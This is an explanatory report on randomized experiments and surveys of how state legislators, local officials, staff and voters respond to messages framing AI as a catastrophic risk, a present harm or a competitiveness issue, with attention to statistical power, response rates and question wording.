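# Experiments on how legislators and their staff respond to AI risk messages

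## How experiments on legislators work and what they measure

Legislators hear about artificial intelligence (AI) from companies, advocacy groups, academics and voters. Some warn of human extinction, others of wrongful arrests or of losing a race with China. A small body of research tests whether the choice of description matters. Researchers randomly assign different messages to lawmakers or their staff, then compare what the recipients do. Much of this work concerns American state legislatures, which introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills between 2019 and 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026).

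Random assignment lets researchers tell whether a message caused a legislator's response. Suppose a state senator attends a briefing on the dangers of advanced AI and sponsors a bill to regulate it two months later. The briefing may have persuaded her. But she may have attended because she was already worried, or the organisers may have invited her because they had heard she was sympathetic. In those cases she would probably have sponsored the bill anyway. Studying a larger audience would not solve the problem, because the reasons people attended could also explain what they did afterwards.

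Random assignment keeps legislators' existing views from skewing the comparison. If a researcher randomly picks 100 legislators from a list of 200 to receive an invitation, the invited and uninvited groups will have roughly equal numbers of members who are already worried about AI, hostile or indifferent. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the invitation caused the difference.

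The comparison estimates an average effect. Each legislator has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the message and Y(0) without it. Only one of them happens, so researchers can't tell whether the briefing persuaded a particular senator. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all the legislators in the study. Researchers can't compute it directly either, but the difference between the two groups' averages is an unbiased estimate of it.

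### Three frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses some of its aspects over others. Three matter here, each with an invented example:

- The catastrophic-risk frame: AI could cause disaster on a vast scale, including human extinction or loss of control. "Companies are building machines that they may be unable to switch off, and a mistake could kill billions of people."
- The harms frame: AI does damage now, such as wrongful arrests, bias or lost privacy. "Police have jailed an innocent man because a computer matched his face to the wrong photograph."
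- The competitiveness frame: AI decides which country or economy leads. "If America hesitates, China will own the technology that the next economy runs on."

Jacobson and her colleagues sort the common frames in AI policy differently, under three headings: the economy and innovation; relations between states, such as rivalry in arms and technology; and ethics, society and human rights. Catastrophic risk has no heading of its own, so an experiment built on this scheme can easily leave out the extinction warning.

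A clean test of frames also keeps everything else the same, including the sender, the length, and the policy request. If a famous scientist signs the extinction email but not the wrongful-arrest email, the researcher cannot tell whether the frame or the signature caused any difference in responses.

### Four kinds of experiment

In an elite survey experiment, officials or their staff fill in a questionnaire with randomly varied wording or background information. They all then answer the same question, so differences in their answers reflect what they have just read.

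The other designs are field experiments, which randomly assign real contact in officials' normal work. A constituent-contact audit sends offices letters or emails in a constituent's name and compares the replies. Researchers have mostly used audits to study responsiveness. They have found, for instance, that racial or ethnic minorities are less likely to get an answer, according to LegBranch's *Are some constituent communications more likely to receive high-level attention?*

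An outreach experiment sends offices a genuine invitation or information, usually from a real organisation, and records which offices take it up. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) did this by emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI.

In a briefing experiment, someone briefs legislators in person. In his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), the political scientist Adam Zelizer used field experiments to study how staff briefings and other sources of information change legislators' positions. In a Niskanen Center interview, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he described meeting about 75 members of a Southern state legislature and briefing each on four bills picked at random from a set of 16.

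Experiments on legislators are fairly rare. Grose (2014) reviewed field experiments on legislatures and courts in *Field Experimental Work on Political Institutions* and cautioned that such experiments cannot answer some of the questions scholars ask about institutions.

### What counts as a response

Researchers can record anything from a mouse click to a vote. In rough order of what the act costs the legislator, the usual outcomes are:

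- A click on a link. It takes a second, no voter sees it, and it commits the office to nothing. Opening an email, clicking, and registering for or attending an event all count as engagement.
- A reply to a letter or email. Someone has to write it, or at least choose a form letter, and the recipient can keep it.
- A survey answer. The respondent has to pick a position, though usually in private. Jacobson and her colleagues told participants that their questionnaire took three to five minutes and that they would release answers only in aggregate.
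- A public statement, such as a speech, an interview or a signed pledge. Opponents can quote it at the next election.
- Cosponsorship, which means adding one's name to a colleague's bill. It goes on the public record and may annoy party leaders or donors, but many cosponsored bills never reach the floor.
- A roll-call vote, a recorded vote in which each legislator's choice is public. It can change the law, and lobbyists and party whips are watching.

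Survey answers and public statements are both stated positions. Responses vary in effort (a thoughtful two-page reply takes more than ticking a box), so types of outcome can be ranked by effort only roughly. Still, an effect on a low-effort outcome is weak evidence of an effect on a high-effort one. An aide may click on a link about human extinction out of alarm, out of curiosity, or because the idea sounds absurd, and these motives can't be distinguished from the click alone.

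### Who is answering

The average US House office received an estimated 65,000 emails in 2020, according to *How congressional offices process constituent communication*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That is about 180 a day. According to LegBranch, members of Congress see only a small portion of what constituents send them, so the "legislator's reply" in a congressional audit is usually written by an employee following office rules.

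Surveys have the same ambiguity. Jacobson and her colleagues first asked whether the respondent was a state policymaker or a "staff member/representative of a policymaker's office", and let both continue with the survey. Their article refers to 129 state legislators in some places and 129 legislative offices in others. "Legislative offices" is the safer description, since staff could also respond.

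How much this matters varies by state. Schiff and Schiff point out that some legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. In a small part-time legislature, the member may well read her own email. In a large professional one, a click is better evidence about the office's attention than about the member's beliefs. That evidence is still useful because staff decide much of what reaches the member's desk. But to learn whether a warning about AI changed a legislator's mind, a researcher needs an outcome that only the legislator can produce. Of the six outcomes listed above, only the vote is sure to qualify. An in-person briefing at least ensures that the legislator heard the message.

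### Assigned a message and receiving it

Many offices never open what researchers send them. In a study unrelated to AI, *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 sitting US legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite extensive outreach, only 11 percent opened it in one experiment and 2.3 percent in the other.

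It is tempting to compare those who opened the dashboard with those who did not. That would bring back the original problem, because legislators who open such things differ from those who ignore them. The safe comparison is between everyone assigned the message and everyone not assigned it, whether or not they received it. Researchers call this difference the intention-to-treat effect. When the message can only affect people who open it, and nobody in the comparison group sees it, the arithmetic is simple:

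intention-to-treat effect = share who open the message × average effect on those who open it

Imagine a message that raises support for a bill by 20 percentage points among the people who read it, which would be a very large effect. With 11 percent reading, support in the whole group rises by 2.2 points. With 2.3 percent reading, it rises by less than half a point. (Kalla and Porter found no benefit even among readers: legislators who opened the dashboard were no more accurate about their constituents' views.)

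An advocacy group planning a mass email should care about the intention-to-treat effect, since it cannot make anyone read the email. Someone who wants to know whether an argument is persuasive should care about the effect on readers. In a survey experiment the two effects are nearly the same, because almost everyone who reaches the question has seen the wording. But the result covers only people willing to take the survey, and Jacobson and her colleagues got answers from under 2 percent of the legislators they emailed.

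### How small an effect a study can detect

Two groups drawn by lot will differ a little even if the message does nothing, and the smaller the groups, the larger these accidental gaps. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs randomized trials of social programmes, gives the general formula. For a yes-or-no outcome it reduces to roughly

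minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where p is the share of people who would say yes anyway, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of an accidental gap. The 2.8 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5 percent level, which means it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80 percent chance of passing that bar when the effect is real, and for that the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The sum is 2.8.

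With p = 0.5, an evenly divided legislature, three cases come out as follows.

| Who is in the study | Sizes of the groups compared | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 129 survey respondents, two groups | 64 and 65 | about 25 percentage points |
| 435 members of the US House, two groups | 217 and 218 | about 13 points |
| 7,355 state legislators, six groups, two of them compared | about 1,226 each | about 6 points |

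The top row is hypothetical because the survey with 129 respondents did not vary its wording at random. If it had, and half of one group had favoured regulation, about three quarters of the other group would have had to favour it for the researchers to reliably detect a difference. The House row assumes that all 435 members take part and all receive the message. Both assumptions are unrealistic and make the study seem better able to detect small effects than it would be.

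For rare acts, the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect is below 6 points, but it is large relative to the starting rate. If 10 percent of offices click on a link by default, groups of 1,226 can reliably show a rise only if it reaches about 13.4 percent, which is a third more clicks. Merging the six groups into two halves lowers the 6 points to a little over 3, but researchers can then no longer compare the individual messages.

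Unopened messages make effects harder to detect, because J-PAL's formula divides the minimum detectable effect by the difference in take-up between the groups. If only half of the treatment group receives the message, the study needs four times as many people to detect the same effect. An experiment that split 2,346 legislators evenly between two groups could detect an intention-to-treat effect of about 6 percentage points. If 11 percent of the treatment group opened the message, the effect on those readers would have to exceed 50 percentage points to be detected.

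Votes are also harder to study because the 7,355 state legislators sit in 99 chambers and vote on different bills. Researchers can pool legislators across chambers to count clicks, but there is no roll call they all share. A study of a single roll call is limited to one chamber, which has about 74 members on average. If a chamber of that size is split into two equal groups, the minimum detectable effect is about 33 percentage points.

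Researchers can get more precise estimates from a small chamber by adjusting for things that predict the outcome, such as party. *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from EGAP, a network of political scientists, gives an example about incomes. Background traits explain about two thirds of the variation, so adjusting for them makes a study of 500 people as precise as an unadjusted study of 1,500. If party and past votes predicted AI votes that well, the House figure would fall from 13 points to about 8.

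Researchers can also use many bills at once, as Zelizer did. With 75 legislators and 16 bills, there are 1,200 legislator-bill pairs, 300 of them with a briefing, and the minimum detectable effect is about 9 points. This design seems hard to apply to general warnings about AI. A legislator briefed on an insurance bill can still serve as a comparison case for an unrelated road bill, but one who has heard that AI might end humanity will have that in mind during every AI vote of the session, so those votes can't serve as comparisons.

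So legislatures have too few members for an experiment to reliably detect modest effects on votes, and the results are easy to misread. As EGAP explains, a null result from an undersized study may mean that there was no effect or that the study had too few people to detect it, and a significant result probably overstates the effect. For example, a message that raised support by 5 points in the US House would move about 22 votes if sent to every member, enough to decide many close bills. An experiment on all 435 members, without the adjustments above, would find a significant effect less than one time in five. When it did, the estimate would be at least 9 points, nearly twice the real effect.

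## What officials say about AI before any message is tested

The share of officials who already agree with a message limits how much support it can gain in an experiment. If 90 percent of a legislature favours regulating AI, even a perfect argument can add no more than 10 percentage points. The surveys below mostly cover American state and local government, and most predate the recent fights over AI law.

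### Support for regulation among state legislators

In December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators an invitation to an online survey on AI policy. By early 2022, 129 offices in 44 states had answered, but none in California or Texas.

Offered a choice between "too soon to regulate" and "start regulating AI now", 65 percent of officials chose to start now, with similar answers from both parties. In another forced choice, 73 percent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. Almost two thirds would support a data privacy law, and 45 percent would make companies assess the risks of certain AI products.

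Democrats and Republicans split over the form that regulation should take. Among Democrats, 67 percent wanted formal government regulation, which the researchers call hard governance. The rest preferred soft governance, in which government monitors companies and offers incentives but sets no formal rules. Among Republicans, 38 percent wanted hard governance, 53 percent preferred soft governance, and 8 percent would let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own expertise in AI.

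The evidence for party disagreement is stronger than the evidence for agreement. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the sample could reliably detect only party gaps of about 25 points or more, by the formula for the minimum detectable effect. The gaps over hard governance and government expertise are larger than that, but a 10-point gap over whether to start regulating now would probably have gone unnoticed. Jacobson and her colleagues suspect that cross-party support for light measures is partly a "pseudo-consensus" that may not survive more detailed bills.

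### How the forced choice shapes the answer

Respondents had to say which of two views came closer to their own, so the 73 percent doesn't show that the legislature is already alarmed about AI, though an advocate could easily read it that way. The first view was that AI's benefits for innovation "are tremendous" and its social and ethical risks "will not be too difficult to address". The second was that the risks "are a major concern" and innovators need to take them more seriously.

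Each option combines two claims. A legislator who thinks the benefits are tremendous but the risks are hard to manage agrees with half of the first option, but will probably pick the second. Choosing the first option also means saying confidently that the risks are easy to manage, which a cautious person with no settled view may not want to do. Respondents could not choose a middle option or "don't know". So the 73 percent includes both people who were worried and people who were only unwilling to say the risks were easy to manage.

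Among Republicans in the same survey, 70 percent chose "major concern" and 61 percent preferred soft governance or self-regulation. If all of them answered both questions, at least 31 percent chose both, so they saw a major concern but did not think it called for formal rules. It is even less informative that 96 percent of all respondents agreed AI "should be carefully managed", because few people would disagree and a legislator can agree while opposing every AI bill.

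Nobody knows by how many percentage points the wording shifted the results, because every respondent saw the same two options. A randomized version could show half the respondents a milder first option, in which the risks are real but manageable.

Another question comes close to setting the competitiveness frame against the harms frame by asking which was more pressing, keeping the United States the global leader in AI or making sure that AI respects human rights and ethical values. Jacobson and her colleagues do not give the percentages, but they do report how answers to 12 questions, including this one, were related among the 91 respondents who answered them all. The main dimension, which accounts for 54 percent of the variation, runs from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and regulation, and respondents' positions on it had little to do with party. In late 2021, then, legislators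 seem to have disagreed about the trade-off between innovation and ethics more within each party than between the parties.

### The rise between 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials of counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew random samples from its contact lists and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, in November 2022.

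| Share agreeing that "AI should be regulated by the government" | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall rise of 18 points is about six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The party balance is not a plausible explanation either, since the second sample had slightly more Republicans. Support rose by 25 points among Republicans and 9 points among Democrats, but it is less certain that Republicans moved further, because the difference narrowly missed significance in the researchers' statistical model.

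The data do not show whether a particular frame, such as warnings about catastrophe or stories about surveillance, caused this rise. Everyone in the second wave had lived through the same months, when ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Microsoft's and Google's chatbots came out, public attention surged, and some officials first tried the technology. The only comparison group is a different set of people from a year earlier.

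ChatGPT is only a plausible cause, and Hatz and her colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences. They cite 191 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022. Some local officials may have become more supportive of regulation because politicians around them were proposing it.

Officials may have wanted more regulation because they had become more worried about AI. Whether they had depends partly on how one treats the many "I don't know" answers. When Hatz and colleagues counted these as neutral, they found no significant change in any of the specific effects that officials expected from AI. When they instead used respondents' other answers to estimate what the undecided would have said, officials in the 2023 wave were significantly more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation.

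A broader question showed a large change without any such adjustment. The share expecting AI to have a negative overall effect on the United States up to 2100 rose from 35 to 55 percent, while the share expecting a positive one fell from 37 to 22 percent. (A randomly chosen part of the sample first read a short prompt about children who might live to 2100, which made no significant difference.)

Support for specific policies, such as stronger antitrust law or a tax on robots, did not change significantly either. This is weak evidence that support held steady, because each official saw only five of the 15 policies. That left around 170 answers per policy in each wave, too few to reliably detect a shift smaller than about 15 points. Still, the clear change was in agreement with the most general statement about regulation, which is easier for an official to endorse than a particular rule.

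### Opinions depend on the use

The oldest of these surveys shows how little a general question about AI can capture. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, reported on 690 local officials whom CivicPulse polled in October 2020. Of these, 555 finished the questionnaire. For nine uses of AI the researchers calculated net support, the share in favour minus the share against:

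| Use of AI | Net support |
|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45 |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 |
| Surveillance of criminal suspects | +20 |
| Responding to 911 calls | +18 |
| Use of military force | −12 |
| Hiring and promoting local officials | −25 |
| General monitoring of the population | −27 |
| Decisions about prison sentences | −32 |

The ninth, decisions about transplant lists, also had more opponents than supporters. Officials who reported using AI themselves tended to be more supportive, while those worried about biased algorithms tended to be less supportive. Average support was near the middle of a five-point scale for self-driving cars (3.14) and autonomous surgery (2.96). The article describes 1 as strong support and 5 as strong opposition, but its interpretation of these averages only makes sense if the scale ran the other way.

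Horowitz and Kahn randomized the order of three blocks of questions, on cars, surgery and other uses, but report no random variation in wording, so their study was not an experiment on messages. Their results are also dated, because in 2020 local officials were judging applications that few of them had seen.

Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about the risks of some uses of AI than others. In the 2021–22 survey of state legislators, 51 percent of Democrats but only 18 percent of Republicans thought that the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 percent. The parties nearly agreed on personalised recommendations, such as those on social media (53 and 48 percent), and on self-driving cars (28 and 31 percent). A message about the harms of predictive policing would therefore have started from a wide partisan gap, and one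 about social media feeds from almost none. An experiment that tests "the harms frame" with a single example may be measuring reactions to that example rather than to the frame in general.

Many officials also expected harm before anyone sent them a message about it. Across their two survey waves, Hatz and her colleagues found that 83 percent of local officials expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050, 69 percent expected more misinformation, and 56 percent thought it would make war between great powers more likely. But 62 percent also expected more innovation. Most of these officials would already have agreed with a message predicting more surveillance or misinformation.

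There is no comparable baseline for the catastrophic-risk frame, because neither the survey of state legislators nor the 2022–23 surveys of local officials included a question about human extinction or losing control of AI. The closest items concerned great power war and autonomous weapons that might cause a "reckless arms race". Jacobson and her colleagues also opened with a description of AI that mentioned spam filters, skin cancer diagnosis, facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. The 65 percent of their respondents who said that regulation should start now probably had those uses in mind.

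### How well informed officials feel

In the pooled 2022 and 2023 data, 54 percent of local officials said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position. The figure in the preprint's summary is 52 percent, compared with 30 percent who did feel adequately informed. In addition, 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

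Officials who feel uninformed may welcome a briefing and change their minds after it. But they may also give answers they hold only weakly, and a survey experiment can shift such answers without creating a view that lasts until the next vote.

Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll of the Ohio General Assembly on 2 March 2026. Forty members responded, about 30 percent of the 132 seats. Most used AI in their legislative work and believed it made them more efficient, but they were unsure how government should regulate AI and which level of government should do it.

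That last question has become much more contentious since the earlier surveys. According to Fortune (2026), states were increasingly regulating AI in June 2026, six months after President Donald Trump warned them not to. Their concerns included chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. The Republican Party had said little about the question in 2021, but a Republican state legislator who says in 2026 that regulation should start now is at odds with a Republican president. The 65 percent predates that conflict, so it would be a poor baseline for an experiment today.

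### Who answers

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Local officials | October 2020 | 690 (555 complete) | Not given in the article |
| Jacobson and colleagues | State legislative offices | December 2021 to early 2022 | 129 | About 2% |
| Hatz and colleagues | Local elected officials | Spring 2022; May–June 2023 | 524; 504 | Not given in the article |
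| Ohio poll, in Axios | State legislators | March 2026 | 40 | About 30% |

When 98 percent of the people invited do not reply, small differences in willingness to reply can produce large errors. Even if state legislators in 2021 were evenly divided on whether to start regulating AI, the survey would have shown 65 percent in favour had 2.3 percent of supporters and 1.2 percent of everyone else answered. Such a difference is plausible because the invitation was for a survey on AI policy, which gave members who cared about the subject more reason to open it.

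The bias could also run the other way, if opponents of regulation were keen to register their objections. Researchers usually check for bias by comparing respondents with the whole population on known traits. The sample looks reasonable by that test. Women made up 32 percent of respondents and 31 percent of all state legislators, and average time in office was similar. Republicans were overrepresented, at 65 percent of respondents compared with 54 percent of all legislators, but weighting the parties to their true shares would only raise support for hard governance from about 48 to 51 percent. However, no register records how interested each legislator is in AI, so researchers cannot weight for interest, the trait most likely to matter.

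The local surveys lean in the opposite political direction. In the 2022 wave, the median township official who responded came from an area where Joe Biden had won 48 percent of the 2020 vote, compared with 39 percent for townships generally. The respondents' areas were also somewhat larger and better educated. Hatz and her colleagues weighted their regressions to correct for this, but the 56 and 74 percent figures are unweighted. Much of the bias should cancel out of the 18-point rise if the same kinds of people answered both times, unless ChatGPT also changed who responded.

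Horowitz and Kahn repeated their main analysis using only people who had answered all the later questions, to check whether those who abandoned the questionnaire had distorted the results. The findings held. The check does not account for officials who never started the questionnaire.

Self-selection is less of a problem for a randomized comparison, but it can still make the measured effect unrepresentative. Officials who volunteer for a survey on AI have probably heard more of the arguments than their colleagues. This earlier exposure, called pretreatment, can shrink the effect of hearing a message again. The state legislators in the 2021–22 survey had one easily identified source of exposure, because two of the three researchers had already emailed state legislative offices about AI in the experiment that the survey followed up.

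## Survey experiments on how AI risk is described

As of December 2026, a search of journals, preregistrations and working papers found no survey experiment testing whether legislators, local officials or legislative staff respond differently to a warning of AI catastrophe than to other text. Unpublished tests may exist, since advocacy groups that test messages for their own campaigns have little reason to release the results. The available survey evidence on the catastrophic-risk frame comes from studies of the general public.

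### Experiments that included officials

The closest thing to a framing experiment on officials and AI comes from the 2022–23 surveys of local officials, in which a prompt about children who might live to 2100 made no significant difference. But that prompt was a reminder that the future is long, which is very different from a warning that AI might end it.

One research team has also run randomized survey experiments on AI regulation with policymakers, their advisers, technology regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public in the European Union and the United States. The project had 1,375 respondents, counting those from 65 interviews, but this total covers all the groups and doesn't show how many legislators took part. The team studied what makes people support passing or revising AI rules, which is a broader question than which frame works best.

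The email experiment on state legislators recorded what offices did with an email, and its messages dealt with competition and ethics. It is therefore not another exception, although a blog post by Schiff and Schiff (2024), *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, introduces it as "survey research".

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of the catastrophic-risk frame often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

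Each participant was in one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style. The experiment did not test the competitiveness frame.

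Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained significant at the 5 percent level after correction for the number of tests.

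| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

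The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, three or four would probably pass the usual significance test by chance.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 percent of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the rise was only about 3 percent of the range and was not statistically significant after the correction.

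These results count against the distraction complaint, at least as far as the public's beliefs are concerned. The only sign of distraction is the −0.42 estimate in the second study, which just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third study was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category, and its estimate was slightly positive. The p-value for that estimate implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a true fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

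Warnings about extinction could still distract legislatures from harms such as biased algorithms. A voter can worry about both at once, but a committee chair with time for only one AI hearing this session has to choose, and could choose extinction while remaining just as worried about bias. A survey of beliefs would not detect this, even if the respondents were legislators.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. That is a fair summary, but the gap did not appear in every rating. Participants thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones and AI less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. It is odd to rate the end of humanity as no more significant than misinformation, and some participants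 may not have taken the scenario literally. The main obstacle for messages about catastrophic risk still seems to be doubt that a catastrophe would happen, and a message that only describes how terrible it would be probably doesn't address that doubt.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policy and about a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on the three ratings of risk, so the results in the table concern what people believe AI might do. Someone can come to see AI as more dangerous and still oppose a law regulating it, perhaps because they distrust the government that would enforce it.

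### What voters find compelling

Advocates who want to influence legislators through their voters care more about what voters do than what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would do most to get them to act, for instance by writing to their representative or adding their name to a petition. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

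The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. On average, a respondent saw each message about three times. A message scores well if people often pick it as most compelling and rarely as least compelling, and a score of zero means that the two balance out.

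Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk ranked last.

The paper's summary overstates the detailed results when it ranks existential risk last "across all demographics". Existential risk was worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. If catastrophic risk means disaster on a vast scale, it also includes weapons of mass destruction, which ranked in the middle while existential risk came last. The poor result may therefore be specific to extinction. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single bad one could greatly lower its average. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist who made someone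 doubt reality did so badly that the theme would have averaged zero without it.

A ranking of this kind measures appeal, not persuasion. To measure persuasion, researchers compare the views of people who read a message with those of people who did not. For example, if 90 percent of voters already want action on jobs, a message about jobs might leave that figure unchanged, but most of them could still pick it as the most compelling of four because it says what they already think. A message about extinction might raise support for a law from 40 to 50 percent and still come last if the unconvinced half find it ridiculous. The scores are also relative, so they don't show whether any of the 18 messages would move people to act, or whether the lowest-ranked theme is weak.

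The winning theme also may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and his colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

<br>

The paper's four writers have a stake in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for the parts of the public most receptive to messages about AI risk. The others work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The writers say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they want policies that would reduce catastrophic risk. They propose winning public support by talking about everyday harms, then using that support to secure safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also help against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this approach could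 stall at symbolic measures such as parental controls for chatbots, and that their psychological explanation, in which people avoid reminders of death, has no direct experimental support in the case of AI.

None of this makes the ranking wrong, and people who worry about extinction had no obvious motive to find that extinction messages fail. But the test bears only on how messages influence legislators indirectly, through voters. A state senator might be unmoved by a direct argument about jobs because she has heard it for years, yet still act after 200 letters about jobs. She might also be alarmed by an extinction scenario that her voters ignore.

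### Political statements about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of persuasion because it includes a proper comparison group. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 people, the control group, read no statement. The rest read a three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician said AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote it. In the pessimistic version, the politician said it would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue, so almost everyone in the comparison who was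 given a statement had taken in the message.

The pessimistic statement is a harms frame, though it concerns future harm to jobs rather than damage AI has already done. No version mentioned extinction or loss of control. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows the difference each statement made, in percentage points.

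| Response | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant effect |

The statements moved people's views in the expected direction. The pessimistic statement had the most effect on optimists, at least about job losses, while the optimistic one affected only pessimists. This is another reason to ask what an audience already believes before predicting how it will respond. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a US experiment on AI's environmental effects with 2,142 respondents, also found a shift in the expected direction, with positive messages lowering support for regulation.

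All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for specific policies, namely redistribution, education and limits on big technology companies. Reading any politician's statement about AI may have made people want politicians to act.

The optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign a petition, while the pessimistic one made no significant difference. A warning about jobs raised demand for government action but did not clearly change people's willingness to act on it. These results don't support the conclusion an advocate might draw from the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, that warnings discourage people from acting.

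About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 percent signed at the end of the survey. Battiston and his colleagues could not match signatures on the website to the statement each person had read, so nobody knows whether the statements affected actual signing.

Two months later they surveyed 2,991 of the same people again, found no remaining differences in policy views, and concluded that the effects had not lasted. That is probably right, but the second survey was too small to be sure. If the groups kept their original proportions, it could reliably detect a difference between the pessimistic and control groups only if that difference was at least about 7 points, the full size of the original effect. Half of the effect could have persisted undetected. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also came between the two surveys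 and may have masked any remaining effect.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians have said so little about AI because talking about it does not mobilize voters and so gains them little. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment included no politicians, and politicians may not know how voters would respond.

### Using the public as a stand-in

Members of the public are far easier to recruit than officials, so it would be convenient if results from the public applied to officials too. An experiment needs about 800 people per group to detect a 6.7-point effect reliably, according to the formula for the minimum detectable effect. Testing three frames against a control group would therefore take 3,200 officials, about 25 times as many as answered the 2021–22 survey of state legislators.

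The best general case for testing messages on the public in place of officials comes from the political scientist Joshua Kertzer. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), he collected studies that had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites. His definition of elites includes current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. For each treatment, he compared the effect on elites with the effect on the public. The effects differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons, and in only 19 (12 percent) after correcting for the number of tests. If that holds for AI messages, a test on the public would usually be a reasonable guide to how officials respond.

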